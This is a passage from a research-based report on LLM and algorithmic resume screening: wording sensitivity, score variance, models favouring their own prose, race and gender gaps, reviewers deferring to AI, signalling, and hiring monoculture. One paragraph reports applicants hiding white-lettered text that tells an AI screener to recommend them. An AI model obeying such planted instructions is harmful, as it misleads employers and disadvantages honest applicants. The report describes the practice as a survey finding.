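GPT-6 Luna's accuracy, averaged over fits and non-fits, was 61%. In the bell-curve model, that corresponds to a validity of roughly 0.3, compared with about 0.15 for the recruiters in Lerner and Bergman's experiment. But those recruiters were predicting how engineers would do in a mock interview, which is probably harder than predicting whether a resume has the label "fit". None of these experiments measured how well anyone performed in a job.

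### The same facts in different words

A resume screen should give the same result when only a resume's wording changes. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) used 102 invented candidates for 17 occupations, with two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates for each. Every resume came in five forms: a bulleted original, a wordier version, one in paragraphs, one in polished AI prose, and one with the jumbled layout that a parser can produce. A program removed versions that changed the facts.

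Six small open models scored each resume separately, and the researchers used the scores to compare candidates for the same job. When the researchers changed the form of both resumes in a pair in the same way, 28.5% to 45.6% of the comparisons came out differently, depending on the model. The most accurate model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored the stronger candidate higher in 78% of pairs, but 30% of its comparisons changed. For two keyword-based methods, only 4–5% of comparisons changed, partly because the rewording kept many of the key phrases, but these methods scored the stronger candidate higher less than half the time.

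A changed decision can correct an earlier mistake, so not every change is an error. In a fifth of the pairs, the two people were equally qualified, so either order was acceptable. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and an employer paying for screening software may well get a more stable model.

In one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, the jumbled layout had the largest effect, changing 47% of comparisons, while extra words changed 25%. If that holds for other models, a badly parsed resume could prevent Doyle from getting an interview even if the parser kept every fact.

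### The same resume, scored twice

Some commercial products give identical resumes different scores. In early 2026, the campaign group Privacy International created ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist on two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. Two staff members each took one of the jobs and applied to all ten of its listings with the same CV. According to Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, scores varied on both platforms, and on Talenteria they varied enough to decide whether an applicant was interviewed or rejected. Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) explains that the testers had set Talenteria to reject applicants who scored below 6 out of 10 and to send those who scored from 6 to 9 to interview. With a threshold like this, a small random change in score can get an applicant rejected. A test with two applicants on free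 trials is too small to show how often this happens to real applicants.

In its reply, Talenteria (2026) accepted that AI scoring can vary somewhat and pointed out that human reviewers also weigh the same CV differently. It said it had used GPT-4-generation models during the test, had since moved to the GPT-5 family, and now let recruiters override scores.

Newer models still score the same resumes differently from run to run. Ul Haq and colleagues had each model score 572 resumes for 11 jobs seven times, then averaged the scores to find the top five candidates for each job. In a typical single run, GPT-6 Luna left 30% of those candidates out of its top five, and GPT-6.1 Sol left out 18%. Tied scores at the cut-off were part of the cause.

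Recruiters may be no more consistent than language models. In Lerner and Bergman's experiment, two recruiters reading the same resume agreed only somewhat more often than they would by chance. Averaging several opinions is also much cheaper with software. GPT-6 Luna cost $0.79 per 1,000 resumes, so averaging seven scores would cost about half a cent per applicant. Averaging reduces random variation but doesn't correct mistakes that the model makes every time. Laya, a small model that returns probabilities instead of text, gave the same score in every run but was barely better than guessing at telling fits from non-fits.

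### Resumes that the model wrote itself

Privacy International's testers also applied with CVs that ChatGPT had written from the job listing. These scored higher than the candidates' own CVs, although they left out the names of employers and universities. Talenteria attributed this to tailored CVs containing more terms that match the posting. Keyword screens have the same weakness, but a language model may also score AI-written text higher for its style.

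In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether models favour their own writing. They took 2,245 resumes written by people before chatbots were common and had several models write a new opening summary for each, based on the rest of the resume. A model then compared its summary with the original and picked the stronger one. Both summaries described the same person, so the choice could not reflect a difference between candidates.

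The larger models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, showed a self-preference of 67% to 82% even after adjustment for length, tone and other measurable features of the writing. This figure is the gap between how often a model picked its own summary and how often it picked the human one, so 82% for GPT-4o means it picked its own about 91% of the time. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates whose summaries came from the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

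The effect in real screening is probably smaller, because the models in the main experiment saw only the summaries, not the work history. Some of it may be a general preference for AI prose, since GPT-4o picked DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own more often than not.

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on cover letters. Eleven models each wrote letters for ten jobs, with 50 candidates per job, and nine of those models scored the letters from 1 to 10. When the scoring model saw only the letter, the most favoured writing model gained an average of 0.45 points. When it also saw the CV, the largest gain was 0.12 points. The degree to which models preferred their own letters when they saw the CV ranged from roughly zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.22 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

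To test whether such small differences could make anyone lose a place, Pagan and colleagues split each job's candidates into a stronger 25 and a weaker 25, based on how the scoring model had ranked their CVs alone. They then gave the two groups letters written by different models. In the worst combination, the stronger candidates had letters from Llama 3.1 8B, which runs free on a laptop, and the weaker ones had letters from DeepSeek V3.2. This pushed 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates out of the top half, in addition to the about two who dropped out even when everyone used the same model.

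Employers can reduce self-preference with simple changes. When Xu and colleagues told the models to ignore who had written a resume, the bias fell from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o. Letting two very small models vote alongside the large one cut the bias to 30% or less for all three large models tested. But the two small models can outvote the large one, so some of this reduction may come from the combined vote being worse at telling strong resumes from weak ones.

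### Race and gender

Studies disagree about which groups language models favour. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Wilson and Caliskan, who added names associated with Black and White men and women to real resumes and had models rank them for real jobs. The models favoured White-associated names, and Black men fared worst.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) found the opposite racial pattern in many newer chat models. The study gave 14 models fictional candidates for about 6,000 entry-level US jobs and asked whether to invite each one to a phone interview. The candidates were again paired so that neither was stronger. The two candidates in each of the 24,024 pairs differed only in having a Black-associated or White-associated name, and a similar test compared men with women.

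| Model | Race gap in invitations | Gender gap in invitations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 2.1 points for White names | 1.9 points for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | not significant | 5.8 points for women |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 3.0 points for Black names | not listed here |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | not significant | not significant |

A field experiment with 108 large US employers found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of White names. By contrast, none of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black ones. Castleman and colleagues also found that models forced to choose between equally qualified candidates tended to pick White men least often, though GPT-5 showed negligible differences.

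Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias from chat models first overcorrected and then moved closer to neutral. That fits the pattern, but GPT-3.5 Turbo is their only model from 2023, so the starting point of the trend depends on a single model. The type of software may matter too. Wilson and Caliskan's models ranked resumes by how similar their text was to the job description, whereas Gao and colleagues' models answered yes or no. An employer that screens by similarity can't assume that findings about chat models apply to its software.

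The average gap also understates how often an irrelevant detail, the candidate's name, changed the decision, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. For Llama 3.1 8B, the name changed the answer in about 3,640 pairs, or 15%. Roughly 2,180 of these favoured the Black-named candidate and 1,460 the White-named one, leaving a net gap of three points.

For the same reason, a noisy model can make bias hard to detect. Ul Haq and colleagues added a name or a stated gender, ethnicity or region of origin to resumes and found no statistically significant effect on the scores or ranks from either GPT-6 model. But these changes altered shortlists about as much as rerunning the model did, so the test could easily have missed a small bias. JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities and gives nearly the same score every time, showed several significant differences, none larger than 0.37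 points out of 100.

Models can also discriminate on traits that these tests hold constant. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) varied educational background as well as race and gender in tests of 12 models. Ul Haq and colleagues cite it as evidence that a university's prestige can affect scores. A comparison of names would not reveal such a bias, which could exclude strong candidates from any group.

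### Does a human reviewer correct the model?

Talenteria, like other vendors, says that its software supports recruiters and that employers remain responsible for the decision. This protects applicants only if the recruiter notices when the software is wrong. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* with 528 online participants, who had four minutes to read five resumes and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all four similarly qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations and controlled their bias.

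Without recommendations, participants choosing candidates for high-status jobs picked a White majority 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the simulated AI recommended only White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. With a milder bias, modelled on real similarity screens, 75% picked a White majority, close to the 74% of recommendations that favoured White candidates. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor often shifted their choices toward them.

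This shows that reviewers can follow a model's biased recommendations, but not that they would choose a worse candidate because of them. The four main candidates were about equally good, so participants could use the recommendation as a tie-breaker without choosing a worse candidate, and the simulated AI never recommended the unqualified person. Most participants also had little or no hiring experience, and their choices had no real consequences.

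Working recruiters in Cowgill's experiment also agreed with a model more often when they knew its picks. Deferring to the model probably helped them, just as the managers Hoffman and colleagues studied did worse when they overruled a job test. Following a good model can therefore improve hiring, but a reviewer who mostly follows the model provides little protection when it is wrong. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* that few studies have compared the fairness of recruiters, software and the two together.

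A reviewer also can't correct a rejection without seeing the application. Employers tend to use automated scoring and ranking before any direct human contact, according to *How are employers automating their recruitment processes*, a report by Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, on what employers told it. A recruiter who reads from the top of the list can remove a weak candidate the model overrated. But if the model puts Doyle 250th out of 300, the recruiter will catch the mistake only if she also reads some low-scoring applications.

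## What happens when applicants write for the screen?

An applicant whom the screen would rank low can rewrite her resume to suit it. Marian Doyle could have a chatbot reword her resume to match the hospital's posting. Her keyword matches would rise from one to five without any false statements, correcting a false negative. But an applicant without her experience could get the same five matches just as easily, and then the matches would no longer help the hospital tell the two apart.

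Economists analyse this with signalling theory, which Michael Spence set out in 1973. A signal is something an applicant does that an employer can see, such as writing a tailored letter. It separates strong applicants from weak ones only if it costs the weak more. If $B$ is what the signal gains an applicant, and $c_s$ and $c_w$ are its costs to a strong and a weak applicant, the condition is

$$c_s < B < c_w.$$

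Suppose 100 people apply to the hospital, 20 of them strong, and the recruiter can interview 20. She picks people with tailored letters first, and an interview is worth $40 to any applicant. A strong applicant can write a good letter about the hospital's accounts in 20 minutes, which costs $10 of her time. A weak applicant has to read up on the subject for two hours, which costs $60.

| Cost to a strong applicant | Cost to a weak applicant | Who writes a letter | Strong applicants among the 20 interviewed |
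|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $60 | Only the strong | 20 |
| $60 | $60 | Nobody | 4 |
| $1 | $1 | Everybody | 4 |

When a chatbot cuts the cost of a letter to $1, the recruiter gets 100 good letters and might as well choose at random. She rejects 16 strong applicants she would have interviewed before the chatbot. Everyone still has to write a letter, because an applicant without one has no chance. The middle row shows that making letters expensive for everybody would not help either.

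### Tailored proposals on Freelancer.com

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where people bid for one-off remote jobs. Each applicant names a price and writes a short proposal. The study covers 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 small coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024.

To measure tailoring, the researchers had a language model, Llama 4 Maverick, mark proposals from 0 to 2 on nine questions. Five were about the particular job, such as whether the applicant had read the details and understood how complex the task was. The other four were about general qualities, such as relevant experience and clear English. The researchers counted the job-specific marks double and rescaled the total to a range of 0 to 18. A proposal that was almost a copy of another by the same worker got no job-specific marks, so it could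 score at most about 5.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications the employer considered, per job | 12 | 17 |
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as a much better score | $25.67 | $14.85 |

A "much better score" means a score one standard deviation higher. The scores and price cuts in the last column come from jobs posted after 26 March 2024. The researchers used clicks and rankings to infer which applications an employer had considered.

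Before ChatGPT, employers favoured proposals tailored to the job, while a proposal's general qualities had no clear effect on hiring. This preference was reasonable because applicants who spent longer reading the posting and writing their proposals tailored them more, and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, the data's closest measure of a strong candidate. Although the average applicant spent only a minute and a half, the differences in time were enough to tell applicants apart.

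After ChatGPT's release, time spent on a proposal still predicted whether the job would end with a five-star rating, but the tailoring score did not. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer had lower tailoring scores. Employers see the proposal but not the time spent on it, so they no longer had access to the useful information. The ratings exist only for applicants who were hired, so the selective labels problem applies here too. Employers still valued tailoring, but about 42% less than before.

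### The simulated market

Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT to estimate whether employers ended up with weaker workers, which can't be determined from any of these measurements. In the model, more capable workers find it easier to write a tailored proposal. Galdin and Silbert fitted it to real bids, proposals and hiring decisions, then simulated hiring without the proposals, so that employers could see only an applicant's price and a few facts such as country and reputation.

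In this simulated market, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. If 30 of every 100 hires came from the top fifth with proposals, about 24 would without them. These figures come from a simulation, and nobody observed such a change on the website. "Ability" is the model's estimate, based on how much effort applicants made and what they charged.

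The simulation removes all the information in proposals, but real employers in 2024 still valued tailoring more than half as much as they had before. The simulation may therefore exaggerate the loss at that time, although chatbots have improved since. Part of the loss also comes from bidding. More able workers tended to have higher costs and ask for more money, so they lost to cheaper rivals once they couldn't show that they were better. That part of the effect would be weaker where the employer sets the pay, as the hospital does.

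In the model, lower wages more than made up for the weaker workers. Employers gained less than 1%, while workers as a group lost 4%. An employer watching its own costs would have little reason to notice that anything had gone wrong.

### What happened to callbacks

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website around April 2023, when it introduced its AI tool for writing proposals. Their data cover 5 million proposals for more than 100,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing. They measured how tailored a proposal was by how much its keywords overlapped with the posting's, giving more weight to distinctive words. They counted a callback when the employer started a private conversation with the applicant.

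After the writing tool launched, tailoring's correlation with callbacks fell by 51% and its correlation with job offers fell by 79%. Applicants had used the tool for only 17% of proposals, but employers couldn't tell which ones. GPT-4 had come out a month before the launch, so the tool may not be the only cause.

Using the tool raised an applicant's chance of a callback by an estimated 3.6 percentage points, from a base of 7%. The estimate is imprecise, and the gain faded after two months. Employers also relied slightly more on past reviews, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 5%. Reviews are harder to fake, but a strong newcomer has none. Employers who stop trusting wording may similarly rely more on degrees and unbroken work histories, which Doyle can't honestly add to a resume by using a chatbot.

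Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall rates of hiring, interviewing or job completion. This is consistent with the simulation, in which employers also hired almost as often as before but chose different people. But it means the evidence for a loss of strong workers depends on the model. Both studies also use data from the same website, so they can't show that the same thing happens to applications for permanent jobs.

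*Labor market signals* (2026), a Tilburg University paper, reports two field experiments on cover letters. Language models improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but the better letters didn't bring more interview invitations. Most of the improvement was in standard passages that mattered less to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on good letters written by people. Easy improvements in wording therefore seem less likely to get an applicant past recruiters than past a keyword screen, at least when recruiters read the letters.

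### When cheap writing reveals skill

AI doesn't have to make applications less informative. In Benzell and Fradkin's podcast *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, who ran the experiment in which a company interviewed engineers its recruiters would have rejected, argued that the result depends on who gains more from the tool. If weak applicants gain more, their letters catch up with those of strong applicants. If strong applicants gain more, the difference between them becomes easier to see. Invented marks for two applicants' work illustrate both cases:

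| | Strong applicant | Weak applicant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| With AI that helps the weak more | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| With AI that helps the strong more | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Cowgill's example of the last case is art, where a trained artist may know how to get a much better image from an image generator than a beginner could. Fradkin suggested that a take-home data analysis might work the same way, because there is almost no limit to how good one can be. But once a cover letter is clear, relevant and free of mistakes, a strong applicant has little left to improve.

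The evidence on letters mostly fits the pessimistic case. On Freelancer.com, the applicants who had written the most tailored proposals before the tool arrived gained 27% less from it than those who had written the least tailored ones. The Tilburg experiments also found the largest gains among weaker applicants. In an experiment by Cowgill and two co-authors, which Cui and colleagues summarize, AI made employers and investors less accurate at screening. In that experiment, unlike on Freelancer.com, the screeners knew who had used AI.

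Employers may still notice some of an applicant's effort. Most applicants on Freelancer.com sent the AI's draft almost unchanged, but the same applicant was more likely to get an offer after spending longer on editing. An increase of one standard deviation in editing time went with a rise of 0.31 percentage points in the chance of an offer, a rise equal to about half the average offer rate for AI-assisted proposals. However, applicants may have edited more carefully when the job suited them, in which case the editing itself would explain less of the increase.

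### Does tailoring lead to harsher screening?

Suppose every applicant to the hospital now matches all five keywords. The threshold of three removes nobody, so the hospital adds a stricter filter to make the pile small enough to read. Applicants work out what the new filter selects for and tailor their resumes to it. Because more of them are rejected, they also send more applications, and the pile grows again. Greenhouse (2026) called this cycle a "doom loop" in a press release promoting a product intended to break it.

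Each step is plausible, but researchers have measured some much better than others. Applications per job on Freelancer.com more than doubled after ChatGPT appeared. That count doesn't separate AI's effect from other causes, and Tyler attributes the rise in British graduate applications partly to a shortage of jobs.

There is less evidence that volume makes filters harsher. The share of applications that employers on Freelancer.com considered fell by about 14 percentage points, so an applicant was less likely to get any attention. But employers considered more applications per job in total, and the figures don't show that they raised their standards. Greenhouse's *The AI trust tipping point* (2026) states that recruiters rely on AI screening as a first filter while volume is overwhelming. This is a vendor's account of its market, and it doesn't show what the same recruiters would do with fewer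 applications.

Applicants say they write for the software. In an earlier Greenhouse survey of 1,200 US job seekers, 41% admitted to hiding text in their applications to get past AI filters, and 52% of the rest were considering it. The hidden text might, for example, tell the model in white letters to recommend the applicant. Fortune (2025) reported that job seekers may see their own use of AI as "leveling the playing field" against employers' filters. This is a stated motive, and no experiment in this report made a filter stricter to see whether applicants tailored their applications more.

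Whether tailoring an application helps depends on who or what reads it. Tailoring works when software counts keywords, and a language model may even favour prose that it wrote itself. In the Tilburg experiments, recruiters were no more likely to invite applicants who tailored their applications. If an employer's software rewards tailoring and its recruiters discount it, applicants have to satisfy both, since recruiters see only the applications that the software passes.

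### Real applicants who look artificial

Recruiters also reject applications because they suspect AI wrote them or that the applicant doesn't exist. Greenhouse surveyed 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in the United States, Britain, Ireland, Germany and Australia for a report published in November 2026. According to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026), 90% believed they had turned away real candidates because an application seemed fake or AI-generated, and 34% said they often did so.

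The 90%, like the 94% in the *Hidden Workers* report, is a share of employers, not of applicants. Employers rarely find out whether an application they rejected was genuine, and "real" means only that the applicant exists. *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* (Kitson, 2026) reports 89% for the 500 British and Irish respondents, but its headline uses the word "qualified" when the survey question was about real candidates. Greenhouse also has an interest in the answer, because it recommends offering every applicant an interview with the kind of voice AI it provides.

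Recruiters have some reason to be suspicious. Of the British and Irish employers, 55% had seen applicants claim skills they didn't have, and 25% had found hidden text aimed at AI reviewers. But polished wording is poor evidence of either, because an honest applicant may use a chatbot only to improve her phrasing. Cui and colleagues also describe current tools for detecting AI-written text as error-prone and unreliable.

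A recruiter who is fairly good at spotting fake applications can still reject many real applicants. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applications are fake, and she correctly rejects 80 of them but also mistakes 10% of the genuine ones for fakes. She then rejects 90 real applicants, more than the number of fakes she catches. If one in ten of those 90 is strong, she has rejected nine strong candidates for a reason unrelated to their ability.

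The software rejects Doyle if she keeps her own wording, but if she uses the chatbot's, her resume reads like dozens of others in the pile and a suspicious recruiter may reject her.

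## What does a wrong rejection cost the candidate?

One wrong rejection can cost a strong candidate a few weeks' pay or most of a year's, depending on how soon another employer offers her a job. If she sends $n$ applications a week, and each has a probability $p$ of leading to an offer, she waits $1/(np)$ weeks on average. Suppose that Marian Doyle would have got the hospital job, which pays $900 a week, and that she sends five applications a week. The hidden workers in Fuller and colleagues' survey received about one full-time offer for every 15 applications. At that rate, she waits an average of three weeks after the hospital's mistake and loses $2,700 in pay. At the rate in Greenhouse's 2026 data, one hire for every 194 applications, she waits 39 weeks and loses about $35,000.

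A longer search may lower a candidate's chances with each later application, though field experiments by Kroft and colleagues and by Farber and colleagues had conflicting results. Repeated rejection may also discourage people from applying and lead some to stop looking for work (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, 2026).

The best causal evidence on lasting harm concerns people who lost jobs, not people whom screening software rejected. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, studied long-serving workers who left firms in distress, so the workers' own performance is unlikely to explain what followed. Their long-term earnings losses averaged 25% a year, and were large even for those who found jobs at similar firms. In *Job displacement and mortality* (2009), Sullivan and von Wachter found that long-serving men had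 death rates 50–100% higher than expected in the year after they lost their jobs, and 10–15% higher 20 years later. Unlike these workers, a rejected applicant hasn't lost years of seniority, so the figures probably far overstate the effect of one rejection. They are more relevant to someone who stays out of suitable work for years because employers keep turning her down.

### When employers repeat each other's mistakes

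The screen with a validity of 0.3 that passes 100 of 1,000 applicants rejects 78 of the 100 strong ones. If ten employers use different but equally good screens, and each strong candidate has an independent 78% chance of failing each one, about 8 of the 100 fail all ten. If the ten employers use the same screen, all of them reject the same 78. Each employer's false-negative rate is 78% in both cases, so no employer could detect the difference from its own records.

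Algorithmic monoculture means that many employers use the same or similar screening software. Systemic rejection means that every employer a person applies to rejects them. The market is concentrated enough to make both plausible. Bommasani and colleagues report that over 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue, in May 2023. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same errors, so buying from different vendors may not make employers' decisions independent.

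Employers can also repeat one another's mistakes without sharing software. In the interview *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (Smith, 2026), Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the 2026 study, describes a degree requirement as a simple algorithm of this kind. If ten hospitals all require a degree, Doyle gets ten rejections even if each hospital wrote the rule itself.

### Four million applications through one vendor

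Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on online games instead of resumes. The data cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The average position drew 2,404 applications.

Applicants play 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The proxy is therefore similarity to current employees, whether or not they do the job well. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and those below 0.5 get the label "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications get this label. The researchers count it as a rejection because an employer with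 thousands of applications is unlikely to look further, but they don't know what each employer did.

Twelve of the games are the same for every position, and pymetrics reuses an applicant's results for up to 330 days, so someone who plays badly once has that result used in every pymetrics application they make during that time. Also, 42 models served more than one company. Someone who applied to two companies that shared a model could get the same score twice, though very few people in the data applied to both.

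Most applicants, 84%, applied to only one position. The table shows what happened to two of the groups that applied to more.

| Positions applied to | People | Share rejected from all of them | Expected share if each position independently rejected 41.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35,712 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 522 | 4% | under 0.02% |

The 4% is about 21 people. The last column is only a rough guide. The researchers calculated their own baseline from the actual rejection rates of the positions each person applied to. It is how often all of those positions would reject if each considered a different, randomly chosen applicant. The observed rate was higher than this baseline for every number of applications.

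A rate above the baseline doesn't prove that sharing a vendor caused it, because employers who judge separately also tend to reject the same weak applicants. Suppose half of all applicants suit the jobs they apply for, and each employer independently rejects 20% of the suitable applicants and 64% of the others. The overall rejection rate is then 42%, and 8% of people who apply to four employers are rejected by all four, close to the 10% in the pymetrics data. For people who apply to ten, the figure is only 0.6%, so this example can't explain the 4%, but a small group of people who suit very few of the jobs could.

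Bommasani and colleagues compared their data with a field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The independence baseline predicted total rejection well in that experiment: 29% of the invented applicants with four applications got no callback, compared with a predicted 33%. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess rejection at pymetrics may therefore come from centralized software. But Kline and colleagues had designed their resumes to be equally appealing, which left employers few differences in quality to agree on. The result would probably be much the same whether or not recruiters tend to agree about real applicants.

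The pymetrics study acknowledges that it has no measure of who was qualified. Nobody knows whether any of the 21 people would have done the work well, so the 4% is not a false-negative rate. The study provides good evidence that one vendor's rejections tend to fall on the same people, but not that those rejections were mistakes.

### How widely would an applicant have to apply?

Software can score people for jobs they never applied for, on a scale recruiters could hardly match. Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to run a random sample of 1,000 applicants through 495 models, and got usable results for 939. Each of those 939 applicants received recommendations from at least 52 models, or 11% of the total.

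Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic search. They listed the models that had assessed each applicant, then added those that had assessed other people who applied to the same employer. For example, if Doyle and another applicant both applied to a bank, and the other applicant also applied to an insurer, they would add the insurer's model to Doyle's list. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. The researchers then drew models at random from each list. The share of applicants rejected by every drawn model fell below 0.1% once 25 models were drawn. If the decisions had been independent, 10 models would have been enough.

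The figure of 25 is an average over applicants with very different prospects. If the least favoured applicant chose 25 models at random from all 495, she would have about a 6% chance of getting no recommendation, and she would have to choose about 60 to reduce that to 0.1%. Even a recommendation only puts an application in front of a recruiter. But these figures cover only one vendor, pymetrics, and applicants it rejects can apply to employers that don't use it.

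### Adverse impact by position

The same study found racial disparities that disappear when all the positions are pooled. Overall, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, so the pooled rates pass the four-fifths rule. Pymetrics got the same result in an earlier audit of its own.

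Bommasani and colleagues then applied the rule to each position separately, counting only statistically significant gaps. About 11% of positions with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and 5% against Asian applicants. Positions with adverse impact against the applicant's group received 25.87% of applications from Black applicants and 14.74% of those from Asian applicants. Among Black applicants, 30.7% applied to at least one such position. The 25.87% figure is a share of applications, although Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives it as a share of Black applicants.

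An invented example with two jobs, based on one in the Stanford HAI article, shows how pooling hides the gap:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate divided by White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.17 |
| Finance | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 110 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 0.92 |

The warehouse model's leniency does not help a Black applicant for the finance job. Bana told Smith that the real data had roughly this pattern.

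If the models for the flagged positions had recommended every racial group at the rate of the most favoured one, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants would have passed, or about 7% of their total, along with 29,320 from Asian applicants, or about 4%. These counts could be underestimates, since only 40% of applicants stated their race. The 25.87% is not the share of Black applicants' applications that the models wrongly rejected. Applicants don't give a name or a college in the games, but Bana guesses that some behaviour in them acts as a proxy for race. She also suspects that many of the employees pymetrics used to train its models came from workforces with little diversity. The study doesn't test either explanation. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to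 a request for comment.

### Why a better screen can make hiring worse

Researchers predicted harm from monoculture before anyone had data on it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that a shared algorithm can lower the quality of hiring even when it is more accurate than the recruiters it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same applicants. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

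Suppose two hospitals choose from three applicants, who are worth $10,000, $2,000 and nothing to whichever hospital hires them. A recruiter ranks the three correctly 70% of the time and in reverse order otherwise. The software ranks them correctly 80% of the time, but gives both hospitals the same ranking.

| | Each hospital uses its own recruiter | Both use the software |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the best applicant gets no job | 9% | 20% |
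| Chance that the middle applicant gets no job | 42% | 0% |
| Chance that the weakest applicant gets no job | 49% | 80% |
| Average total value of the two hires | $10,260 | $10,000 |

When two hospitals use separate recruiters, the second often notices a strong applicant whom the first missed, but if they share software that overlooks her, both hospitals miss her. Each hospital still has a reason to buy the software. When both use recruiters, each gains $5,130 on average. If one switches to the software, it gains $5,820 and the other gains $4,820. The other then does better by switching too, which leaves each with $5,000.

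Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, such a trap exists for any level of recruiter accuracy. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top choice in either must still be better on average than that ranking's second choice. Second, a firm choosing second must do better when the firm ahead of it ranks less accurately. They show only that some algorithm more accurate than the recruiters would make both firms worse off, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm would improve hiring.

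In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that a single employer does no moral wrong by rejecting someone for an arbitrary reason, such as the colour of her shoelaces, because employers don't generally owe applicants a sensible decision. They argue that the wrong arises when the same arbitrary rule shuts her out of a large part of the job market. For example, if the few graduates of one college in a vendor's training data happened to be poor employees, a model could learn to reject everyone from that college, and every employer using it would then reject them too. Excluding someone on this scale needs a justification, they argue, and an arbitrary rule can't provide one. Even a rule that helps employers may not justify it. The software could also pass every standard test of fairness between groups while misjudging the same individuals each time.

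*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models built from shared parts fail the same people. It divided the rate at which all the models failed the same person by the rate expected if their errors were independent, so a ratio above 1 means that failures are concentrated. On credit and census data, models trained on the same records generally had higher ratios than models trained on separate samples from the same source, although their accuracy was nearly identical. The concentration was greater for individuals than for racial groups, so comparing group averages could miss it. Building on the same large pretrained model had mixed effects, and in image tests the models trained from scratch had the most concentrated failures. These tests did not involve hiring, but they suggest that sharing components doesn't always make errors more alike.

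### If the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the exclusion objection fails because vacancies are limited. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 model.) If 90 firms each hire one of 100 applicants, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. An applicant rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, since the first firm's runner-up may be the next firm's top remaining choice. In the three-applicant example, too, exactly one person goes without a job in either column. The 2022 paper had already conceded that some people must be rejected everywhere when applicants outnumber jobs.

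This argument is correct about totals, and it probably applies to pymetrics. Its models recommend 58% of applicants on average, so most employers could fill their jobs from that group. The argument is weaker where a fixed rule leaves a job empty, as a knockout filter can when few applicants meet it. Hedden and Raghavan also acknowledge that firms could compete for the same few people and fail to fill their vacancies. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that outcomes can improve greatly when firms act strategically on a shared algorithm's output instead of following it.

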